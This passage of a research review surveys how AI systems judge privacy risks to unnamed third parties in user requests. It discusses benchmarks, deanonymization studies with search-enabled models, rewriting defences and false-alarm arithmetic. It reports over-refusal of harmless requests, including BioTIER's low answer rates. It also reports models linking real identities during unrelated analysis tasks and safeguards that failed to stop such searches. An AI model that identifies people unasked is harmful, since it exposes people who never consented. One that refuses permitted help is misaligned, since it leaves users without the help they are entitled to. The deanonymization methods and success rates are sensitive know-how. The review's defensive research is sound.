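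However, the scores understate how well some models did, because an incomplete list normally counts as wrong, and so does a complete one with an extra person added. Qwen2.5-72B got 61% to 64% of its lists right, and the markers labelled about another third as partial matches, so it seldom missed everybody. Incomplete lists are still a problem, because an operator relying on one would fail to protect the clients it left out.

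All eight models are also about two years old, and newer ones would probably list people more accurately. But even a perfect score from a newer model would be uninformative on the two questions with constant answers.

### Which parts of judging are reliable

Large current models seem fairly reliable at finding clues in a text if they are told whom and what to look for. They can also follow a rule about what to report. *QuasiLeak-Bench* changed the policies on 500 messages so that some hidden attributes no longer needed hiding. The four hosted models tested dropped 95% to 99% of the groups they had previously reported for those attributes, while the median small model dropped only 69%.

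An operator with a small model may therefore get better results by having the model report everything it finds and an ordinary program apply the policy. Splitting the job this way raised Gemma 4 12B's score from 24.0 to 30.6 on the same messages but lowered the scores of several other small models, so an operator would have to test it first.

A judge is much more reliable when it reports people than when it reports nobody. When GPT-5.6 Sol reported a group that matched a real one, an average of 93% of the phrases it quoted were real clues. But its recall was 77, so it lost almost a quarter of the available credit, and most small models lost nearly all of it. An operator can reasonably use a judge to find people who need protection, but shouldn't conclude that a text is safe to publish because the judge found nobody.

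Models are also unreliable at listing all the people in a scenario, and their lists depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *IDP-Bench*, according to one of the graders, Llama 3.1 70B listed the right people under at least one of the five wordings in 90 of the 97 scenarios, but under all five in only 56. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 84 and 27. The researchers had turned off the usual randomness in the models' output, so most of this variation came from the wording. Asking several times and combining the lists would probably catch more people but also produce more false alarms.

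It is still unclear whether a judge can tell a harmful use of information from a harmless one. *IDP-Bench* has no harmless scenarios, so it can't settle the question, and *QuasiLeak-Bench* doesn't test this because it supplies the policy.

### The missing test

A search of the research literature found no test that measures how often a judge notices a third party whom a user describes by role, relationship or event in a request to an assistant.

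Several studies come close to testing whether language-model judges notice unnamed people. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 generated conversations. People often talk about partners and parents in conversations of this kind, but the study measured only what a model could infer about the user. *MuPPET* (2026) tests what private information an assistant leaks in conversations with several participants, rather than whom it notices.

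Baroud and colleagues tested the most relevant kinds of description, but in hospital notes about patients. Their tagger missed most events and was wrong about more than four in five of the phrases it marked as events.

A good test would start with sets of requests that differ in one respect. For example:

| Request | Refers to a real person? | Could a colleague identify them? | Could a stranger? |
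|---|---|---|---|
| "The only nurse on our ward last night gave my father the wrong dose." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A nurse at some hospital once gave my father the wrong dose." | Yes | Probably not | No |
| "Nurses on night shifts are overworked." | No | – | – |
| "In my novel, the only nurse on the night shift poisons a patient." | No | – | – |
| "The driver who hit a cyclist outside our school on Friday was drunk." | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, from the news |

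A judge that looks for the word "nurse" would treat the first four requests alike. So would one that always answers "yes" or always answers "no", a problem that *IDP-Bench* can't detect. About half of the requests should not describe anyone identifiable.

Language-model judges' answers are hard to check because annotators would have to guess how many people fit each description. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a town, with employers, staff lists, rotas and a local newspaper, and writing requests about its residents. A program could then count how many residents could be "the only woman on the board", given what a stranger knows from the newspaper, a colleague from the staff list, or an operator from the user's account details.

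An invented town would be tidier than a real one, so the researchers would also need some real requests. They could recruit teams of colleagues who all agree to take part, ask some of them to write requests about the others, and see whom the rest of the team can name from the requests.

The judge should get only the request, without a profile of the person it is supposed to find. It should first answer an open question, such as "Which real people does this text refer to, if any?", and then a direct one, such as whether someone could identify the nurse in the request. Comparing the two answers would show how much the judge depends on hints. Some requests should spread the details over several messages, and each question needs several wordings. The models that write the requests should come from different companies than the models under test, so that no model benefits from recognising its own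 style.

Scores should count people rather than phrases, because finding four mentions of one person doesn't make up for missing another. They should also be reported separately for people described by role, relationship or event, with enough examples of each. Baroud and colleagues had only 30 events in their test set, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. To measure a recall of around 80% to within 5 points, researchers would need about 250 examples of each kind. With three kinds and an equal number of harmless requests, the test set would have about 1,500 examples, less than a third of the size of *QuasiLeak-Bench*.

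## Finding a person from a description with web search

A stranger used to need hours of searching and reading to work out who fits a description, and few people would spend that long identifying someone else's manager. Language models with web search now do much of this work in minutes, and researchers measured in 2026 how often the models name the right person. Nearly all the tests used people who had described themselves, so the results are indirect evidence about people described by others, such as managers, nurses and drivers.

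### A hospital file and a press release

People could link descriptions to names long before language models. The state of Washington used to sell, for $50, a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state in a given year. It contained no names or street addresses but included each patient's sex, age in months, postcode, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) used local newspapers to match names to some of the records.

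The full results are in Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015). The 2011 file covered 648,384 hospital stays. Sweeney found 66 news stories from that year about people in hospital, mostly after car crashes. A typical story gave the person's name, age and home town, the hospital, and the date of the incident. Of 81 people who had gone to hospitals in the state, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record, ten matched two, 11 matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A reporter reached eight of the 35 by phone, and all eight confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records also contained details the newspapers had not mentioned, such as drug dependency or venereal disease.

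Sweeney started with names and found the matching records, but a reader could also start with a record and find the name. A record of a 60-year-old man hospitalized after a motorcycle crash in October describes an event, and his name is in the newspaper. The patients wrote neither the records nor the stories, so this is one of the few studies that measured the identification of people described by someone else. Washington later removed some details from the $50 version and limited the full file to applicants who pass a review.

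In *OC v Commission*, an EU court had to decide whether a description without a name identified someone. In May 2020, the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) announced that it had uncovered a fraud by a Greek scientist. It didn't name her, but described her as young and promising, with a father who worked at her university, a grant of about €1.1 million from an EU research agency, and a project that supposedly involved more than 40 researchers. This short description combined a role, a relationship and an event. A German journalist worked out who she was, and the scientist sued for damages as "OC".

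The EU's General Court dismissed OC's claim in 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*, the General Court held that she had not shown that a reader could identify her from the press release alone, or by means a reader was reasonably likely to use. She argued on appeal that the General Court had considered only an average reader with no other information, and had therefore ignored the journalist, as well as relatives and colleagues who knew about her project.

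The Court of Justice set the ruling aside, holding that the General Court was wrong in law to find that OC was not identifiable, as eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* reports. The case went back to the General Court, which in October 2025 ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000, according to FRA's *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*. OC was fully a third party, since OLAF wrote the text and she had no say in it. She was probably easier to find than most third parties, because large research grants leave public traces.

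### Scientists and forum users

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI. Of these, 125 were with scientists, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who mentioned published work and used a model with web search to look for it. The model found the right publication for six of them (25%). Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to that group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

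Li checked the matches by hand and rejected one of the seven in which the model had the highest confidence, because the scientist's paper was probably still under review. Li also found that the models' safeguards did not reliably prevent such searches. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

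Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their model gave names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They judged nine of the names correct but can't be sure, because nobody outside Anthropic has the correct answers.

To get reliable answers, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a search-enabled model a summary of each user's posts. The model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the model identified 25% to 52%, with a precision of 72% to 90%.

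Lermen and colleagues also ran larger experiments without open web search, in which a program had to match a profile against a fixed pool. The table gives the share of people the program matched correctly when they set it so that 90% or 99% of its answers were correct.

| Task | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 54% | 45% |
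| Same task, with a method from before language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Match 9,781 Reddit users' film comments in one forum to their comments in others | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Film comments reveal much less about a person than a career does, and the match rate depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the program matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third party who appears in a single request is more like the users with one film in common, unless the request contains a detail as distinctive as OC's grant.

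All these scientists and forum users had written or spoken about themselves. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most people with anonymous accounts, since people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are making little effort to hide their identity.

### When nobody asks for a name

A model can also identify someone while doing another task. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models pairs of data sources, one of them anonymised, that shared details about one person. When the request was for ordinary analysis and did not mention identifying anyone, Claude 4.5 still linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 when asked to identify the person.

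The test had only twenty cases, and the researchers built each pair so that exactly one link existed. But the result is a problem for a safeguard that judges only the purpose of a request, because the user's purpose was innocent and the models still identified the person. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced these identifications, but they then did worse at the task.

Ko and colleagues also used search histories that AOL published in 2006 without its users' names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and excluded those in which people had searched for their own names. A Gemini model with web search produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

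These people had typed their queries in private, so their search histories are closer to chat logs than forum posts are. The researchers picked the 40 from a huge collection for their distinctive content, so the result is not a rate for ordinary users. Search histories also contain queries about illness, lawsuits and family crises. Once someone attaches a name to a history, the people it mentions as "my sister" or "my husband" become easy to identify too.

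Models can do some of this without web search. In a test with anonymous Netflix ratings, models had to find one person among 1,000 from two film ratings with slightly wrong dates and scores. GPT-5 identified the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for a program experts had designed for the task. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the program, at 53.3%, often because it failed to pick one of several plausible people.

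### AgentDoxx

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most detailed test of web search. It started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about their work. A language model collected facts about each person from those pages, and another turned the facts into an invented interview about using AI at work. The researchers removed all personal names and checked for other direct identifiers. Thirty people tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, so the interviews at least sounded natural.

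Wen and Li then told models to identify the interviewee. They tested 15 setups, which differed in the model, the amount of reasoning and access to web search. They blocked results from r/IAmA. The five best setups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run, so an operator's rules for its own assistant don't apply to them.

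Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without search, from what they had learned in training. When Kimi K3 could search, it often did so only to check a guess. In 22.4% of the interviews, it looked up the correct name before any result had shown it, and in 19.1% it looked up the name only after seeing it in a result. Without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people it had guessed but only 25% of those it had found through search.

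Setups usually failed because the right person's name never appeared in the search results. When it did appear, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time, but even the best setup found the right name for only 53.3% of the interviews. The main protection for these people was therefore that searches didn't find them. Someone with no searchable page has much more of this protection than someone with a vaguely worded one.

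People with public careers were not always easy to find. The setups identified professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%, counting only the models' high-confidence answers. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

### Masking, false details and instructions

Wen and Li tested several protections on 143 of the interviews. At least one of 12 setups had already identified the person in each interview, so the rates without protection are high. The table gives the share of people identified, first as an average over the 12 setups and then for two of the strongest.

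| Protection | Average | Kimi K3 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Masking with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| Deleting phrases that a trained model picks | 35.1% | 54.5% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 44.1% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 7.0% | 50.3% |

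Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, partly because the names were already gone. In 85.3% of the masked interviews, at least one setup still identified the person. Wen and Li attribute this to ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period, which contain few words that a typed detector would mark. This is the best evidence so far that role descriptions can lead to a name after masking, although the interviewees were describing themselves.

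False details halved the average, but some models detected contradictions among them and attributed these to transcription errors. Every setup failed on only 44 of the 143 interviews. False details also make a text useless to anyone who needs the facts. A small model trained on records of successful identifications did about as well as the false details by deleting 2.64% of the text.

The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest average effect, but its effect also varied most across setups. Two setups, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped naming the right person altogether, while GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting still named the right person 58.0% of the time.

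In 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the right name had appeared in its search results, and in 58% its answer still described the person in some detail. An operator that stores search results along with chats could therefore have a record of the person's name even when the assistant's answer leaves it out. This is a good reason to control what a search returns and to delete search records, instead of checking only the final answer.

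### Why real interviews gave far fewer matches

Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and got 43 matches (3.4%). A match counted only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. The interviewees have not confirmed the matches, so a few may be wrong.

The rates in these studies vary with how the researchers chose the people:

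| People | Identified | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 67% | Had linked to their own LinkedIn pages |
| People in AgentDoxx | 47–48% (best setups) | Had given their identity on Reddit and linked to pages about their work |
| Scientists in real interviews | 9 of 33 (27%) | Had talked about their past research |
| All scientists in real interviews | 9 of 125 (7%) | No selection for public traces |
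| All professionals in real interviews | 43 of 1,250 (3.4%) | No selection for public traces |

(The 9 of 125 assumes that none of the other 92 scientists was identifiable, which is probably too optimistic.)

Everyone in AgentDoxx had volunteered their identity and had at least one web page, and the interviews reused facts from those pages, often in similar words. Journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors and actors made up 57% of the sample, whereas 1,000 of the 1,250 real interviews were with the general workforce.

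The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that most working people have nothing online that matches what they say about their jobs. The test on real interviews also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and strict rules for accepting a match, but these seem to explain only part of the gap. The model named 72 people with high confidence before the repeated runs, and even if all 72 had been correct, the rate would still be under 6%. GPT-5 Mini, also a small model, identified 24.8% of the constructed interviews on its lowest reasoning setting.

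Still, 3.4% is not negligible, since the same rate across a million chats would mean 34,000 people. The rate may also rise as models improve and as more papers and staff pages appear online.

### Managers, nurses and drivers

None of these studies measured how often a search-enabled model finds a person from a user's description of somebody else. For private individuals, the rate is probably well below AgentDoxx's 47%, because most of them have a smaller public record than a journalist or a professor, and a user who mentions someone in passing reveals less than a person who talks about their own work at length. The answers in an AgentDoxx interview total about 800 words, whereas "The only nurse on the night shift gave my father the wrong dose" has 13, and the rota that would identify the nurse isn't on the web.

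A manager is easier to find if the reader can first identify the user. Li warns that some scientists criticised colleagues or collaborators in their interviews, and that these relationships could suffer if the remarks became known. Suppose a scientist complains about "a co-author who never checks the data", and a model finds the paper. If it has five authors, the other four are candidates, and none of them agreed to an interview. So the rates for people who describe themselves also matter for third parties, because finding the writer is often the first step towards finding everyone they mention.

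Private individuals are usually hard to find, but people involved in news events are the main exception. The people in the news stories Sweeney studied were mostly ordinary residents who had been in a crash or an assault. They hadn't published anything about themselves. The stories referred to 111 people and named 86 of them, so a reader who knew roughly what had happened and where could often get a name from a single article.

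Most crashes don't make the news, however. The hospital file contained 5,232 stays after motor vehicle accidents, while the four news sources Sweeney searched yielded 51 people in such accidents, or about 1%. A search of every local website would find more. The accidents that people ask an assistant about may be the unusual or serious ones, which are more likely to be reported. A question about "the driver who hit a cyclist outside our school on Friday" could therefore lead to a name if the user names the school, but no study has measured how often this happens.

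Bystanders probably fall in between. A news report may name the driver and the cyclist but refer to a witness only as "a parent". If a user then writes that the witness was "my neighbour, who teaches at the school", a web search may identify the event and the school's staff page may give a short list of names, though neither source would be enough alone.

### Wrong names

A wrong identification harms someone other than the person in the text, so wrong identifications should be counted separately. The models in AgentDoxx often named more than one candidate for the person interviewed. For the six strongest search-enabled setups, only 18% to 45% of all the names they gave were right. Counting only high-confidence names raised this to between 89% and 97%, but that doesn't protect the people wrongly named if a user acts on the less confident answers. When the right name was in the search results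 but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

A model's stated confidence is not always a good guide to whether its answer is right. When Wen and Li removed search from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, it became more confident and less accurate, and the share of its "very high" confidence answers that were right fell from 99% to 55%. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, by contrast, gave far fewer confident answers without search.

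Even a good precision in a test can become a poor one in use. The Hacker News model gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%, and everyone in that test had a LinkedIn page to find. Lermen and colleagues argue that this rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary profiles. Suppose that they are right, and that someone runs the model on the same 338 people plus 3,000 who have no findable page. It would produce about 222 further wrong names and no further right ones. Its precision would then be

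226 / (226 + 25 + 222) ≈ 0.48

So a model that was right nine times in ten would now be wrong slightly more than half the time. Most third parties in chat logs have no matching page, so running a search-enabled model over a large log is likely to produce many false accusations.

Replacing true details with false ones can make this worse, because the false details may fit someone else. Wen and Li point out that steering a model towards an unrelated person only moves the harm to that person. Vaguer details are safer in this respect, since "a hospital worker" could describe many people.

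A description can identify the right person and still be inaccurate. According to eucrim, the Court of Justice also found in OC's case that the General Court had distorted OLAF's final report when it held that part of the press release contained nothing inaccurate. A user's angry account of a manager may be no more reliable than the press release, and a model that finds the manager's name links that account to a specific person.

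### Rewriting text against search-enabled models

Researchers have started to design rewriting tools with web search in mind. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, present AURA, a tool that uses a search-enabled model to find details that could identify the person in a given text. It masks the phrases that reveal those details and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It then writes several sets of replacements and picks one that hides the most while keeping as much useful content as it can.

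Li and colleagues tested the rewriting method on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that a search-enabled model had previously linked to a person or a small group. After rewriting the interviews, they had three models try to identify the interviewees again. To measure how useful the rewritten interviews were, they counted the pairs of facts a reader could still recover. Each pair linked something about the interviewee's background to something they had said about AI.

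| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Guess-and-rewrite loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with a fixed list of eight attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA with a list for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The ranges for the number of people identified cover the three models that tried to identify them and, for AURA, the different models that did the rewriting. The detailed prompt protected people less than the short one, probably because it also told the model what to preserve. Another method, which replaces words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, reduced the number identified to zero on its strictest setting but kept none of the useful content.

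The list of attributes to hide made the biggest difference to AURA's results. With the same model and the same eight attributes as the older loop, AURA protected people about equally well and kept more of the content. It protected them much better when it could add whatever was distinctive about each interview. In RAT-Bench, a rewriting tool also did well only when it was given the details to hide. AURA comes closer to solving this problem because it builds the list itself.

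The results are promising, but the sample is small. Even if a method leaves none of 53 people identifiable, the true identification rate could be as high as about 6%. None of the three models that tried to identify people (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) was among the best five in AgentDoxx. Li and colleagues also say that AURA offers no formal guarantee against future models.

AURA also protects only the interviewee. To cover third parties, it would need a separate list for each person in the text, including the co-author who never checks the data. A search-enabled model would have to make each list by looking for ways to identify that person, so the tool would be investigating the people it is meant to protect. That may be worthwhile once, under supervision, before a company publishes a set of interviews, but it is much harder to justify for every message that mentions somebody's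 manager.

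## How often harmless mentions are flagged

Most messages that mention somebody's manager need no safeguard. People ask an assistant how to word an email to a boss, whether a sister is being unreasonable or how to apologise to a partner, and the person they describe is usually no worse off. Such requests are probably common, and users can't ask about a difficult boss without mentioning the boss. A safeguard that often wrongly flags these requests as privacy problems will interfere with some of the most useful advice an assistant gives.

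A judge that checks only whether someone can be identified would flag "My manager keeps cancelling our meetings", which would help neither the manager nor the user. It makes more sense to count a flag as correct only if the request could do the third party real harm, which is also closer to contextual integrity.

### One correct flag in twelve

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests that mention a boss, partner or relative, and 1% of them are a real concern. A judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. (All these figures are invented.) The judge flags 900 of the 1,000 concerning requests and 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only 900 of its 10,800 flags, or one in twelve, are correct.

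In general, if π is the share of requests that are a real concern, s is the share of those that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*) and c is the share of harmless requests that it lets through (its *specificity*), then

share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

For half the flags to be correct, the judge could raise only 900 false alarms in 99,000 harmless requests, a specificity of 99.1%. That is one-eleventh as many false alarms as it raises now. Catching more of the real cases would hardly help, because even if the judge found all 1,000, only one flag in eleven would be correct at the current false alarm rate.

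The share of requests that are a real concern matters just as much, and an operator will usually have to guess it. The table gives the share of flags that are correct for a judge with 90% sensitivity.

| Requests of real concern | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |

An operator could send every flagged request to a second judge. If that judge were also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, 810 real cases and 990 false alarms would remain, and 45% of the flags would be correct. But two language models will probably make mistakes on many of the same requests. If one wrongly flags a message about a boss's illness, the other is likely to flag it too, so the gain would be smaller.

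Showing that a judge is good enough also takes a fairly large test. A judge that raised no false alarms on 100 harmless requests could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. It would have to raise no false alarms on about 330 to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 0.9%, the level at which half its flags are correct.

### Details that the question needs

One way to avoid false alarms is to keep any detail the answer depends on. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor who has back pain from lifting boxes, lives in Springfield, has two children and asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. An ordinary redaction tool might remove all four facts, but the question is about the job and the back pain, so only the town and the children can be removed without harming the answer.

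The researchers used language models to write short first-person texts that mix needed and unneeded details, each with a question. Five annotators corrected the labels, which left 2,307 examples. About half the occupations and health details were necessary for the answer, compared with 19% of relationship details and 1% of names. This suggests that typed detectors can delete names and rarely spoil an answer. The figure for relationships probably doesn't apply to requests about third parties. The writers in these texts describe themselves, and the researchers deliberately added unrelated facts, whereas in a question about a marriage the relationship is the subject.

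Ponomarenko and colleagues then trained small models to tell the two kinds of detail apart and tested them on 150 excerpts from Reddit. They wrote the questions for 100 of these themselves, because it is often hard to say what a real question requires. These are the results for details that each model had managed to locate:

| Model | Needed details recognised | Unneeded details recognised |
|---|---|---|
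| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69% | 59% |

Even the trained model would therefore have removed about a fifth of the details that the questions needed.

Removing too much makes answers worse. The researchers generated one answer from a text with every detected detail masked and another from a text with only the unneeded details masked. A language model that could see the original text preferred the second answer in 80% of the Reddit cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it in 79%. The instructions were to choose the answer that the original text supported better, which may favour an answer that simply repeats the text's details. The comparison also did not measure how much worse either answer was than one based on the full text. Still, a tool that deletes "mom" and "friends", as Azure's did, would presumably worsen answers to a question about a family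 in a similar way.

*PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering third parties. In one example, a hiring manager asks whether a candidate suits a research job, so the assistant needs the candidate's degree and work history but not her phone number. The 2,842 invented examples include texts about several related people, such as colleagues or a parent and child. Models and 25 graduate students in data security had to pick the smallest set of personal details that would answer each question. The table gives F1 scores, with a range for GPT-4o because the researchers tried several prompts.

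| Text | GPT-4o | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.63–0.72 | 0.95 |
| Long or crowded with details | 0.36–0.46 | 0.90 |
| Several descriptions combined, 7.5 people on average | 0.57–0.67 | 0.92 |

People did much better than GPT-4o here, although they had done much worse than newer models at finding weak clues in *QuasiLeak-Bench*. The tasks are different, since most people can see that a question about someone's qualifications has to include her degree, but hardly anyone notices that a juice box suggests diabetes.

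When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the personal details in the text to choose from, its F1 score on texts about one person rose from 0.63 to 0.84. This is some evidence for finding the details first and judging them in a separate step. The tests date from early 2025, so current models may have closed much of the gap. F1 also combines missed details with unnecessary ones, so these scores don't show the false-alarm rate.

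### Details that people would leave alone

Some details are harmless whether or not the question needs them. Lee gives the example of two bank accounts at the same Korean company. One receives an employee's wages, so a tool should mask it, while the other receives customers' premiums. A detector that looks only for account numbers will flag both.

Lee's "keep" labels take such roles into account, and four annotators accepted 88.42% of those they checked. Three language-model judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Solar Pro 4) accepted only 35.06%. At first sight, the models wrongly flag most of the details that people consider harmless.

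The gap is much less informative than it looks, because the annotators and the models had different tasks. The annotators saw a detail without its label and chose "mask", "keep" or "cannot judge". The models saw details already presented as harmless and had to say whether that was valid in context. The models accepted 29.19% of the "keep" labels based on SPY's rule, while the annotators accepted 26.27%. The models' rate is not reliably different from their 35.06% for the other set of labels, so their answers hardly depended on which set they saw. This could equally reflect excessive caution or the question they were asked.

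The annotators also belonged to the project, though they didn't see the labels. Most of the details labelled "keep" in these synthetic Korean documents belong to organisations. Of the 6,780 details with that label, only 58 were people's names, while 1,851 were landline numbers and 1,653 were email addresses. A model that wrongly hides a helpline number might still handle a mention of "my sister" correctly.

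Another of Lee's tests measures over-flagging more directly, using 100 documents in which at least three of the four annotators agreed on what to do with each detail. Some systems masked everything a detector found. Others passed those findings to a language model to work out whom each detail concerned, then used a fixed rule to decide what to mask.

| System | Harmless details masked | Personal details left exposed |
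|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99% | 20% |
| K-EXAONE, no examples | 97% | 20% |
| K-EXAONE, three examples | 65% | 21% |
| Solar Pro 3, no examples | 86% | 21% |
| Solar Pro 3, three examples | 41% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 30% | 36% |
| Small systems trained on Lee's data | 3–5% | 1–4% |

Giving the language models three solved examples reduced false alarms for all of them, but GPT-4o-mini then exposed more than a third of the personal details. The trained systems raised far fewer false alarms and exposed far fewer personal details. However, they had been trained on documents made in the same way as the test documents, and nearly all the harmless details were in sentences that a model had inserted. On documents that a separate program had written from start to finish, the trained systems masked 11% to 34% of the harmless details.

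The best of these figures is still below a specificity of 99.1%, and all of them are calculated per detail rather than per request. If a request contains three harmless details and a system has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each, it will flag at least one detail in 14% of such requests.

Disagreement among annotators may also limit how well a judge can meaningfully score. When Lee compared the annotators, any two of them gave the same answer for about 89% of the details. If careful people disagree this often, a judge that agrees with one of them 99% of the time has mostly learned that person's habits. An operator can avoid this problem by measuring false alarms only on requests that everybody considers harmless, of which there should be plenty.

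### Counting only the writer

SPY counts only the author's details as personal, which avoids most of these false alarms. In an example from Savkin and colleagues, Nuria Batista, a marketing coordinator, writes that a client is threatening legal action at the office of an attorney, Emily Brown, and gives the office's address. A program that marks both names would be correct about Batista but wrong about Brown, because Brown didn't write the text.

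The reason for the rule is sensible. Savkin and colleagues want to stop tools from marking Apple's helpline or the name of Microsoft's chief executive, and a lawyer's office address is probably on her website too. But the rule would give the same answer if Emily Brown were the user's sister and the address were her home. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out people close to the author, and they say that nobody should use the dataset in a real product. (Their instructions make one small exception, for phone numbers that belong to the author's relatives.)

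A judge that followed SPY's rule would raise no false alarms about bosses, partners or relatives in the 100,000 requests, but it would miss all 1,000 real cases. It would still be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the other judge. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for comparing safeguards when most requests are harmless, and an operator needs to know the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

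### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal tests measure a related problem, how often a model declines to answer prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two of the older tests, XSTest (214 safe prompts) and a 962-prompt subset of OR-Bench covering ten sensitive categories. It counts both direct and indirect refusals.

Such tests no longer distinguish current models very well. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models thousands of prompts from public test suites and found that the models answered nearly every prompt in the classic over-refusal suites.

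This is encouraging, but it leaves much uncertain about requests that mention bosses and partners. A model that answered all 214 prompts in XSTest could still refuse up to about 1.4% of similar ones, which is more than the calculated limit of 0.9%. The usual way of reporting results also hides how often models refuse privacy prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* averages the refusal rates of both tests, so a model that refused many privacy prompts and few others would still have a low average.

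Saturated scores can also hide differences between models. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared newly generated prompts with old, fixed tests. On harmful requests, the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models differed by 1.1 percentage points on the old tests and 8.3 on the new ones. Saturated scores on harmless requests could hide differences in the same way.

Deniz and colleagues test privacy and over-refusal separately. Their privacy test fills SPY's documents with invented personal details and checks whether models withhold them. Their over-refusal test consists of harmless questions based on Wikipedia. A model could do well on both and still refuse to help someone write to a sick manager, a harmless request that involves personal details. IDP-Bench has a similar gap because it counts sharing as wrong in every case.

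A general test can also miss false alarms caused by a safeguard for one subject. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on harmless biology prompts, and most answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, and the study attributes most of the low scores to Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Although these results concern biology, a strict privacy safeguard could have the same effect. A company that adds one should test it on harmless requests about other people, even if the model scores well on a general test.

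### What to do with a flag

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. With one correct flag in twelve, there are eleven false alarms for each real case, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in the real case outweighs the trouble it causes in the other eleven.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit if the flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no help | Prevents the harm, unless the user rewords the request |
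| Redact the request before answering | A vaguer or less accurate answer | Keeps details from the model |
| Ask the user | A few seconds and some irritation | Catches careless sharing, but not lies |
| Answer, but limit lookups | Usually nothing | Stops the assistant from finding out more about the person |

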